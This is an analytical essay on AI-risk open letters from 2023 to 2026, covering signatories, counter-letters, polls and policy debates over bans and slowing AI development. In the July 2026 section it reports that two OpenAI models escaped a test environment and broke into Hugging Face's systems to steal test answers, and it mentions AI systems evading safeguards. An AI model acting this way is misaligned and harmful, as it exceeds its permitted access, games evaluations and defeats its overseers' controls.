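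Lazar and his colleagues made the most specific version of this charge, arguing that the rules the industry's leaders had proposed for future rogue AI would "further cement their power". For example, a company with billions of dollars can afford the lawyers and safety tests needed to get the kind of licence Altman supported, but a new competitor may not be able to. Ng worried that legislators would spend time on an AI that might launch nuclear weapons instead of on privacy or competition laws, which would be less convenient for technology companies.

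The companies' lobbying is the best evidence for this reading. Confino (2023), in *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*, cites a report by *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of their proposed AI law. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reports that Altman had also threatened to leave the European Union over the law. He therefore supported regulation in general while resisting the most advanced regulation that any large democracy was considering. This doesn't prove insincerity, because the European draft covered matters such as facial recognition and the disclosure of training data, and someone who feared extinction could consistently think those parts badly designed.

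Both explanations may be true of the same person. Altman's blog post makes it likely that he believed in the danger, and the lobbying suggests that he still did not welcome rules that would bind OpenAI soon. His signature adds little evidence for either point because signing required little of him. Suppose that 80% of company heads who feared extinction would sign such a text, and that 60% of those who did not fear it would sign anyway for the publicity. A signature would then raise the probability that a particular head was sincere only from 50% to about 57%. If the text had obliged signatories to stop training new models, few insincere heads would have signed, and a signature would have been much stronger evidence of sincerity.

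In May 2026, when several CEOs were predicting that AI would destroy large numbers of jobs, LeCun told the public, "Don't listen to CEOs." Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that they had a vested interest in exaggerating the power of their products. It is reasonable to discount the executives' signatures on the statement for this reason, but most of the list would remain. Commercial motives can't explain why Bengio signed, or why many professors with no AI company to promote did.

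### Signatories who qualified their support

Schneier published his explanation on 1 June, two days after the launch. He had been thinking of a talk he gave that April about technologies becoming too powerful for society's systems of government, and he put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket". He admitted he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" instead of the comparison, and ended by telling himself to "learn not to sign on to group statements".

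The organisers could have guessed Schneier's opinion from his 2018 book. In a passage he reprinted in the same post, he had written that he was less worried about AI than about other technologies, and regarded the fear of it "more as a mirror of our own society". He did not say that he had asked the Center to remove his name, which was still on the list in October 2024.

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, signed the statement as head of the AI company Inflection. But in September 2023, while promoting a book, he told *MIT Technology Review* that "the existential-risk stuff has been a completely bonkers distraction" and that there were a hundred or so more practical issues to discuss, such as privacy and bias. In the same interview, he also said he wanted governments to restrict AI systems that improve themselves without human oversight, and suggested licensing such work in the way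 that handling anthrax or nuclear materials is licensed. Perhaps he thought the risk was worth preventing but that people were talking about it too much.

Schneier misread the sentence, as he more or less said himself. It presupposes that a risk of extinction exists, so its wording did not allow for his view. Suleyman's position is easier to reconcile with the sentence, because he accepted that some kinds of AI needed strict control and complained about how much attention the subject received. Even so, it is odd to call something both a global priority and a distraction. Krueger's view that extinction is more likely than not is consistent with the text. The wording therefore explains why Krueger and a researcher who puts the risk at one in a thousand could both sign. It only partly explains why Schneier signed, because he was misled by a comparison that the organisers had chosen to include.

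Nobody knows how many other signatories read the statement as Schneier did. Schneier has a popular blog and Suleyman was giving interviews, so signatories with similar doubts and a smaller audience may have gone unnoticed. Nobody seems to have interviewed this group as Struckman and Kupiec interviewed signatories of the pause letter. But even if half of the roughly 310 AI scientists on the list did not think that AI might cause extinction, about 155 did, which is enough to refute the idea that only a handful of eccentrics were worried. The list was never good evidence of what most of the field thought, so Schneier's mistake makes little difference on that point.

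Lazar and his colleagues tried to infer the signatories' beliefs from their behaviour. They argued that if the industry's leaders thought existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they should have closed their data centres and handed everything to governments. The leaders did not, so most signatories probably thought the danger was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. Schneier agreed. The argument applies to anyone who thought extinction both near and likely, but less well to an executive who thought the risk small or expected a less careful competitor to continue anyway.

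### The BCS counter-letter of July 2023

BCS began collecting signatures for its own letter on 7 June, eight days after the Center published its statement, and released the letter on 18 July. It said the letter was meant to counter "AI doom". The signatories stated that "AI is not an existential threat to humanity", and that it would transform the world for the better if people made the right decisions about its development and use. They also wanted Britain to lead on professional standards for AI, with a code of conduct, international collaboration and properly funded regulation, so that "Coded in Britain" would become a mark of quality. Taylor (2023) reported in *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’* that most of the signatories were based in the United Kingdom, where the government was preparing to host a summit on AI safety that autumn.

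The BCS letter was longer than the Center's statement and combined a claim about extinction with a campaign for British standards. The sign-up page, *Sign our open letter on the future of AI*, said that by signing, people agreed that the UK could help lead and implement international standards. This explanation did not mention that they were also denying an existential threat, although the letter below it began with that denial. Someone who cared mainly about professional standards might have signed without thinking hard about extinction, much as Schneier had signed without noticing the word "extinction".

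BCS also had an interest in the outcome. It awards professional qualifications in computing, and its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, said that "licensed and ethical professionals" should create and manage AI. This interest raises the same kind of suspicion that critics had about Altman and his licences, and the suspicion deserves about the same weight. It is a reason for caution about why the organisers wrote the letter, but it is weak evidence on whether their claim is true.

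By 14 July, 1,374 people had signed. BCS's *The future of AI* gives only about 55 of their names, or 4%, as a "selected list" of people who had consented. The last fifteen names run alphabetically only from Ahmad to Ewart. Readers therefore can't check what the other 96% knew about AI.

The published names include some authorities. Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh has worked on automated reasoning for decades, Max Bramer chaired the institute's specialist group on AI, and Luciano Floridi, then at Oxford, is a well-known philosopher of information. Others ran consultancies, tested software or worked in banking, and several held posts in BCS. Few appear to have built large AI models, and none listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic as an employer. The BBC's headline, *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good*, nevertheless described them all as experts. They may well have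 been experts in their own fields, but a specialist in software testing has no obvious advantage over a physicist on the Center's list in predicting whether AI could kill everyone.

BCS also did not report how many people it had asked to sign. It has around 70,000 members, so if it had invited all of them and nobody else, about 2% would have signed.

The BCS letter had about twice as many signatures as the Center's list had by late 2024, but the two counts are not comparable measures of expert opinion, because the Center sought eminent people while BCS invited any supporter to sign on a web page. No name seems to appear on both published lists, though few of the BCS names are public, so some overlap is possible. In 1992, by contrast, some people signed both the Warning and the Heidelberg Appeal.

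Together, the two lists show that informed people publicly disagreed about whether AI threatened human existence. A journalist who wrote that "experts" feared extinction, or that they had dismissed it, was therefore leaving out the other side. The Center's list is more informative about what AI systems may become able to do, because many of its signatories build them and readers can look up every name. But neither group has a record of successful predictions about whether such systems would then kill everyone.

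The two sides were closer on policy than on extinction. BCS called the pause letter unrealistic and thought halting development would only help bad actors, but BCS's signatories still asked for regulation and international cooperation. BCS preferred rules on how people use AI to rules on the technology itself, whereas Altman wanted governments to license the companies that make the largest models.

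## The 2025 calls for red lines and for a ban on superintelligence

The 2023 extinction statement asked governments to treat the risk as a priority, without saying how. In the autumn of 2025, campaigners published two texts with more specific demands. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, released on 22 September, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. A month later, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Governments will miss the 2026 deadline. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the 2023 statement, did not sign the call for a ban.

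### What the red lines call asked for

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which they launched during the United Nations General Assembly. The OECD reported more than 200 prominent signatories and over 50 organisations at the launch. On its website, the campaign now claims the support of over 300 people and 90 organisations.

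The signatories warn that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and worsen dangers such as engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children and mass unemployment. They do not mention extinction. They want an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" to be in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

The organisers define a red line as a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Their examples of forbidden uses include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and passing off an AI system as a human. Their examples of forbidden behaviours include helping people develop weapons of mass destruction, and self-copying or major self-improvement without human authorisation. They would also forbid companies to develop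 any system that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it.

These are only examples, however. The organisers say that the campaign does not endorse any specific red line, and they leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Signatories therefore agree that there should be red lines, but not on which ones. A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons would barely affect an AI company, whereas a strict ban on self-improvement could stop research that the company values highly.

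This may be why several senior people at AI companies felt able to sign, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security, and Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind. Several well-known Chinese researchers and the Chinese AI company Z.ai also signed. Their signatures are evidence that the worry extends beyond the West, though none of them can commit the Chinese government.

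Some signatories are legislators. Scott Wiener wrote California's AI safety legislation, and Brando Benifei helped steer the European Union's AI Act through the European Parliament. Both did that work before they signed, so their signatures are not evidence that the call persuaded any lawmakers.

### Why governments will miss the deadline

On 23 November 2026, five weeks before the red lines campaign's 31 December deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a summit on AI safety in Barbados by asking member states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted them to develop it within a year, which would be almost a year too late for the campaign. States that have yet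 to begin discussing a framework will not have an agreement with working enforcement by the deadline.

The signatories demanded a finished agreement, but the organisers had described a more modest goal on their website. They wrote that by the end of 2026 somebody could initiate a General Assembly resolution that welcomed red lines and invited negotiations, or a group of willing states could start negotiating a treaty. Like Max Tegmark with his six-month pause, the organisers seem to have asked for more than they expected.

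Two joint declarations came closest to the modest goal. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. The signatories wanted companies to test models before release, and asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and convene states when AI crossed a capability threshold. This is close to a red line, though the leaders did not use the term.

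On 9 November, France and five other countries signed a second declaration in Paris with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), as the Prime Minister of Canada released it, commits them to a common framework for evaluating the most capable models. By the Barbados summit, 18 heads of state and government had signed, according to French President Emmanuel Macron. The declarations are not treaties, and neither the United States nor China signed the September text or was among the first signatories in Paris.

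American opposition is the largest obstacle. President Trump told the General Assembly that September that his country "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). But the disagreement extends beyond the United States. On 25 November a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, for a draft resolution endorsing the UN as a place for governments to discuss civilian AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union had objected. The European Union has a strict AI law of its own, so it is unlikely to have been objecting to regulation itself. Still, agreement on what to prohibit is a long way off, because governments have not yet agreed on where to discuss AI.

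Fifteen months was a plausible time in which to negotiate a treaty. The organisers cite the 1997 treaty banning landmines, which governments negotiated in about 14 months. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, but it still did some good because most of the countries that joined stopped laying mines. A treaty on AI without the United States and China would do much less, since it would not bind most of the companies able to break it.

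The campaign may have helped to spread its vocabulary. By September 2026, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was calling for red lines, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). That month, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But the leaders who signed the September declaration first cited AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and then warnings from leading scientists and executives. The incidents probably influenced them more than the previous year's list of signatories did, although they might have paid less attention to the incidents if nobody had been warning about such things.

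The organisers' account of their progress needs some caution. They report that the same six dangers came up at all six of their workshops, held in five countries, and see this as a possible agreement about what is unacceptable. But people who attend a workshop on red lines mostly want them already, so their agreement may not reflect wider opinion. Under a heading about events since the launch, the organisers also list US Vice President Vance and Pope Francis among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails. However, President Trump has rejected such a scheme, and Francis died five months before the launch.

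### The prohibition and its two conditions

The Future of Life Institute released its statement on 22 October 2025, the day Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), is now dated 27 March 2026, which can mislead readers about when the statement was released.

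The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". It sets two conditions for lifting the ban: "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Its preamble lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to "potential human extinction". The preamble also says the statement aims to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

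Companies could keep and improve their existing systems, so the demand is narrower than the pause of 2023. It could also last much longer, since it has no end date. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed it and defended it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, interprets it to mean that nobody should be allowed to do anything with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence under present conditions. Stuart Russell, another signatory, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. On his reading, superintelligence would be treated like a new drug, which a company may not sell until it has shown the drug is safe. Researchers who later drafted an international agreement to carry out such a prohibition thought it might have to last for decades.

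The condition about scientists makes the law depend on a measurement of expert opinion, but the statement does not say whose opinion would be measured or what share would count as a broad consensus. If the threshold were 90% of AI researchers, just over 10% could keep the prohibition in force. A politician who wanted to keep it could cite a counter-letter with a few hundred signatures as proof that there was no consensus, much as James Inhofe argued in 2004 that controversy proved there was no consensus on climate change.

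The condition about the public is no more precise. It could mean a majority in an opinion poll or a vote in a legislature, in one country or in all of them. Under this condition, the public could refuse to let anyone build a machine that outperforms them at everything, even if every scientist were satisfied that it was safe.

### Bannon, Rice and the papal adviser

More than 2,000 people had signed on the day of the launch, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. Mowshowitz counted 32,214 soon afterwards, and the total has since passed 71,000, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected through its own petition.

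The AI scientists include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Russell. Hardin announced five Nobel laureates among the signatories, of whom only Hinton won the prize for work on AI. Two of the others are physicists, one is an economist, and one accepted the Peace Prize on behalf of a campaign against nuclear weapons. The religious signatories include two American evangelical leaders and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. Stephen Fry, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the musician will.i.am, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan also signed. Signatories from American politics include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice; and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and formerly the country's most senior military officer.

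A list like this is useful to a legislator who fears that opposing superintelligence will tie her to one political camp. Bannon and Rice agree on very little, so she can cite either of them to voters who would distrust the other. The number of signatories adds little reassurance, because even if all 71,000 were American adults, they would be only about 0.03% of the country's adults.

The list is weaker evidence of what experts believe than the one from May 2023. Even if everyone who signed the extinction statement had also signed this one, they would make up less than 1% of the total. Hinton's and Russell's signatures are as informative here as on any other statement, but the total is almost no evidence of what AI researchers believe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* argued that critics used to dismiss the danger for lack of mainstream scientific and public support, and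 that the breadth of the list showed opinions were changing. It may show a change among public figures, but the best-known scientists on the list had already warned of the danger in 2023, so their signatures are not evidence of a change among scientists.

In one respect, the wide range of signatories suits the text better than a list of specialists would. A priest or a trade unionist has as much right as an engineer to say whether people should want a superintelligent system at all, because that is not a technical question. Whether such a system would stay under control is partly a technical question, though, and an actor has no special knowledge of it.

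### The company heads who did not sign again

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who had all signed the extinction statement, did not sign the call for a ban on superintelligence. Steve Wozniak, who had signed the pause letter, also signed this call, but Elon Musk, the pause letter's best-known signatory, did not.

The most likely explanation is that the extinction statement required nothing of a company, whereas a chief executive who signed the call for a ban would have been asking the law to forbid his own plans. By 2025 many leading companies had the stated aim of building superintelligence. The same three men signed the extinction statement but not the call for a ban, which supports the view that their signatures in 2023 were weak evidence of any willingness to accept limits. It doesn't prove that they were insincere about the danger, because someone may fear extinction and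 also think that a ban would fail or would stop only the careful companies.

Mowshowitz suggested asking the 2023 signatories to reaffirm the original sentence. This would be a good way to learn why an executive rejected the prohibition on superintelligence. An executive who still reaffirmed the sentence would be objecting to the remedy. Refusing that too would mean the executive had changed their mind about the risk or about what it was wise to say.

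Hinton signed the superintelligence statement, although he had not signed the pause letter and had objected at the time that the research would just happen in China. The prohibition names no country, so it would apply in China too, but the statement does not explain how to make China comply.

### The poll released with the statement

The institute also released a national poll of Americans. Hardin reports that 5% supported the status quo, which he describes as unregulated development, while 73% wanted robust regulation. He also reports that 64% thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. His press release omits the exact questions and the number of people polled, and refers readers to a separate document for the full results.

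The wording probably matters a great deal. Many respondents would have known little about superintelligence beyond what the pollster told them, and they would answer differently if the description emphasised loss of control rather than curing diseases. The Center for AI Safety summarised the same result by saying that two in three adults believe superintelligence should not be created "at least until it is proven safe and controllable". Proof is a stricter standard than scientific agreement, and a respondent might accept one and not the other.

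Tegmark, the institute's president, overstated the poll's findings when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." He apparently subtracted the 5% from 100, but the other 95% would include people with no opinion and people who wanted only light regulation. The 64% figure is a fairer measure of support for the statement, and it is still a clear majority. If the pollster drew a representative sample, it is also far better evidence of public opinion than the signatures.

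### Is the ban too vague, or impossible to enforce?

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House until that summer, called the statement counterproductive and silly. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with Ball, recounts his argument. Ball thought that people enjoy signing a call for safety, but that any policy that carried it out would be much less pleasant to sign. He argued that without worldwide coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. Coordination strong enough to prevent that would require a global body with almost unchecked power, which he thought worse. He also couldn't see how existing research could continue if a company first had to show that its results would be safe. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and described the text as a "Stop AI" letter.

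Krishnan's objection is the easier one to answer. He did not expect even human-level AI soon, and if he was right, a ban on superintelligence would have stopped very little for years.

Ball's argument about power is harder to answer. The blogger Scott Alexander questioned Ball's assumptions about what form the policy would take, and asked why it would be worse than doing nothing. The red lines organisers suggest a body that falls well short of world government, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites but does not rule the countries that own them. Large data centres are about as hard to hide as nuclear plants, but what goes on inside them is harder to judge, because nobody can be sure how capable a model will be before training it. An inspector would have to limit something measurable, such as the amount of computation, and would probably stop some harmless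 research along with the dangerous kind. The pause letter had the same difficulty with "more powerful than GPT-4".

Tegmark replied that reformers called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that rules on child labour are far easier to implement. He was right, since an inspector can recognise a child in a factory. But Tegmark's point about the order of events still holds, because legislators usually write definitions after a campaign has persuaded them to act. Alexander similarly defended vague statements, arguing that they let people discover that others share their concern, after which somebody can work out a plan. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, agreed that it was not a detailed policy proposal and that much work remained.

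This defence is a good one for a statement whose declared purpose is to create common knowledge. It also limits what readers can infer from the signatures, which are evidence that Bannon and Russell both oppose a rush to superintelligence but not that the two would support the same bill.

By September 2026 the institute was asking for specific laws. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, called for licences to develop or release a system, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. He also wanted countries to shut unsafe companies out of their markets, and Macron has suggested something similar for companies that reject the Paris principles. Countries can do this without a world authority, which partly answers Ball, but it would not deter a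 company from building a dangerous system it never intended to sell. In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill against superintelligence.

Strong demands can also damage a cause, and Mowshowitz thinks the pause letter did. He declined to sign it in 2023 but was glad it existed, which he now calls a mistake. In his view, it weakened the extinction statement that followed, because for years opponents treated anyone who worried about AI as a supporter of the pause. Some opponents may treat the prohibition the same way, judging by Krishnan's label for it.

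### Organisations and video creators

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute promoted another text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), on keeping humans in charge of AI. Its most prominent endorsers are more than 40 organisations, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) presented them as a coalition of conservative, progressive and civil society groups with shared principles.

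An organisation's signature usually records a decision by its leaders. The teachers' union has well over a million members, but its signature doesn't show that they all support the declaration, still less that they are experts on AI. But a union has staff and money, and can ask its members to phone their representatives, so 40 organisations may worry a legislator more than 70,000 individuals who each filled in a form. The declaration provides no new evidence about what AI researchers believe.

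The Center for AI Safety, whose 2023 statement named no policy, has also moved towards demanding action. In 2026 it promised to deliver a petition for "a global slowdown through international agreements" to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The petition is part of Team Human's campaign *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, led by popular video creators who claim more than 300 million subscribers between them. The form asks for a postal code so that the organisers can send each signature to the signatory's representative.

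## The July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies

On 28 July 2026, the head of Anthropic and more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways of controlling the speed of AI research, in case the world ever needs them. The request was milder than the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. This is the only AI letter for which outsiders can estimate how many people could have signed, because they know roughly how many people work at these companies. In the months that followed, the United Nations and the US and Chinese governments all took up the dangers of AI, but there is little evidence that the letter was the reason.

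### An option to slow down later

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society "may need the option to buy time", but competition pressures each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not specify any tools, but these might include ways for one country to check that another had slowed its training.

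The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now. Some headlines were wrong about this, including ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). A few clearly do, such as Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote beside his signature that people had to coordinate to slow down the race in order to survive.

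The letter came out a week after OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One signatory, a data engineer at Meta, called the break-in an undeniable warning sign. In June, Anthropic had also called for a coordinated way to pause. Many employees were therefore probably already thinking about the subject when they were asked to sign.

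The signatories from Anthropic include its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four other co-founders, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. Those from OpenAI include its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and a co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and Anca Dragan, who leads its safety work, also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and a vice-president for AI research, Dawn Song. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter.

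The letter had 1,134 signatories at its launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

### About 4% of the staff

On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask counted the signatures from three companies and divided each count by the number of staff the company had on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduced his figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

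| Company | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

If the signatories meant what they signed, at least about a tenth of Anthropic's staff and a thirtieth of OpenAI's agreed with the request. The true shares could be much higher, because nobody has published how many employees saw the letter and declined to sign. The non-signatories in Trask's figures include any employees who first heard about the letter in the news, and any who agreed with it but dislike petitions. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff and that far more than 4% of the biggest names had signed.

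The shares also understate support among the people who know most about AI, because the staff totals include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. Suppose that 40% of Anthropic's employees are researchers or engineers, and that they supplied 85% of its signatures. About 21% of its technical staff would then have signed, more than twice the published figure. These percentages are invented, because Anthropic's signatories often gave no job title or only "Member of Technical Staff". The signatories also include some recruiters, account executives and a content producer.

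The list was only hours old when Trask counted it, but the total grew by just 17% over the next five days, despite heavy news coverage. Even if all 1,324 signatories had worked at these three companies, they would have made up 5% of the staff.

Other problems make the shares too high. The figure for Google DeepMind seems to divide signatures from all of Google by the staff of DeepMind alone. The signatories listed under Google include a security officer at Google Cloud, for example. If a quarter of the 199 worked outside DeepMind, its share would fall to about 1.5%. Trask also counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which could count someone twice if their entry included the name twice. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day with slightly lower counts of 533, 330 and 191, but using these would lower the overall share only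 to 4.0%. Errors in the LinkedIn data could raise or lower the shares, because some former employees never update their profiles and some current ones have none.

The 9.8% of Anthropic's staff who signed the letter did not necessarily expect a catastrophe. The letter's request does not contain the word "extinction", and its signatories held different views. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that people might urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development in the near future.

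Anthropic's share was about three times OpenAI's, which may mean that its staff are more worried. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with an emphasis on safety, and it has probably attracted people with the same concern. But the difference may also be because its chief executive signed or because the letter reached more people there, and the shares don't show which explanation is right.

### What it cost to sign

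Most of the signatories, unlike whistleblowers, did not risk their jobs, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters the day after the launch that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He also said that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials. OpenAI employees who signed after these remarks were publicly agreeing with company policy.

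Many of the first 1,134 signatories may have signed before they knew that their employers would endorse the letter. But an Anthropic engineer who saw Amodei's name on a draft list would have had little to fear from signing. Signing may even have slightly helped the engineer's career there, which would make the signature weaker evidence that the engineer agreed with the letter.

Nearly a quarter of the first signatories, 267 people, kept their names off the public list. Dozens of them worked at Anthropic, so fear of their employer does not fully explain the choice. They may have wanted to avoid online abuse or have been thinking about future employers. Readers have to trust the organisers that these people exist and work where they say they do.

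Signing was probably harder at Meta. On the day of the launch, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, criticised rival companies for discourse "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and told the *New York Times* that tightly controlling AI would be "abandoning our values". The 62 people from Meta on the first list, some of them anonymous, endorsed something close to what he had attacked. Their signatures are therefore individually better evidence of sincere belief than those from Anthropic, although Zhao and Song were senior enough to be fairly safe.

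Some signatories took a further risk with their employers by adding a comment. Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made existential risks from AI much more likely. Only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left a comment, so the comments are a poor guide to what the rest thought.

A real slowdown would cost many of these employees money, because they own shares in their companies. But the letter did little to make that loss more likely. The employees made no promises about their own work, unlike the biologists who signed Paul Berg's letter in 1974, who promised to postpone their own experiments.

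### "Pace" instead of "stop"

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, went through the letter clause by clause and thought its wording hid the danger. The letter opens by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares wrote that this phrase describes a disagreement among experts over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%. He added that somebody would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed like that about it.

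He objected most harshly to the words "To realize AI's potential", which he thought presented AI as a good thing that needed slightly more caution. The letter gives three purposes for buying time, and he considered the first, addressing "emerging risks", the strongest. But he suspected that readers were supposed to take this to mean models that break out of test environments, while signatories could take it to mean machines that outcompete humanity. He also thought that security measures would be futile once AI was improving itself in earnest, so mentioning them made the problem sound more manageable than it was. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Even so, he was glad the letter existed.

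Mowshowitz agreed with much of this and preferred Soares's sentence to the original. But he replied that using the word "stop" would have lost the organisers many signatories, and that the ambiguity was deliberate. He thought they had said about as much as they could without losing important signatories. They avoided words such as "pause", which people associated with earlier campaigns, and separated preparing to slow down from doing it. Soares read the reference to "work already underway" on monitoring new models as a pretence that the companies had things under control. Mowshowitz thought it was a pitch to the White House, which had spent two months restricting the release of some models.

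Nobody tested a stronger version, but the list of signatories gives Mowshowitz's view some support. Dean Ball, who was by then working at OpenAI, signed the letter even though he had called the 2025 superintelligence statement silly. He didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan. His colleague Vie McCoy also signed, but told her followers that she was not in favour of stopping. Both would probably have declined to sign a letter with Soares's wording.

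Mowshowitz's defence also makes the letter weaker evidence for Soares's view. If the organisers chose words that people with very different fears could accept, nobody can tell from a signature which fear the signatory has. The letter shows that many senior people inside the companies consider a loss of control plausible enough to prepare for, but not how many of them expect extinction.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed to establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate, a reason that holds despite this problem. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, similarly hoped that coordination would become possible once people in both countries and at all the companies saw that the others wanted to slow down too. A deliberately mild text can do this among people who already know what their colleagues mean by it, but it works less well on someone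 who doesn't, such as a senator.

### Objections from people who oppose a slowdown

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The signatories had partly anticipated this by asking for an international effort, which leaves the question of whether such an effort could succeed. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the letter, answered in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026) that he thought the Chinese government had as much interest in controlling AI as anyone. He admitted that a trustworthy agreement would be very difficult, and that both sides would need ways to verify it. He added that the leading Chinese companies publish their models, so outsiders would notice if they stopped doing so. However, a company could train a more powerful model in secret while continuing to release weaker ones.

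Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, accused the signatories of bad faith. "They could just stop," he wrote. The signatories answer that a company that stops alone will be overtaken, possibly by a less careful one. This is a good reason not to stop for years, but a weaker reason to avoid shorter delays. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and he told the United Nations that September that OpenAI had slowed down alone before and would do so again. He also denied that OpenAI was locked in a race that prevented it from slowing down. His denial is in tension with the letter, which his company endorsed, about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

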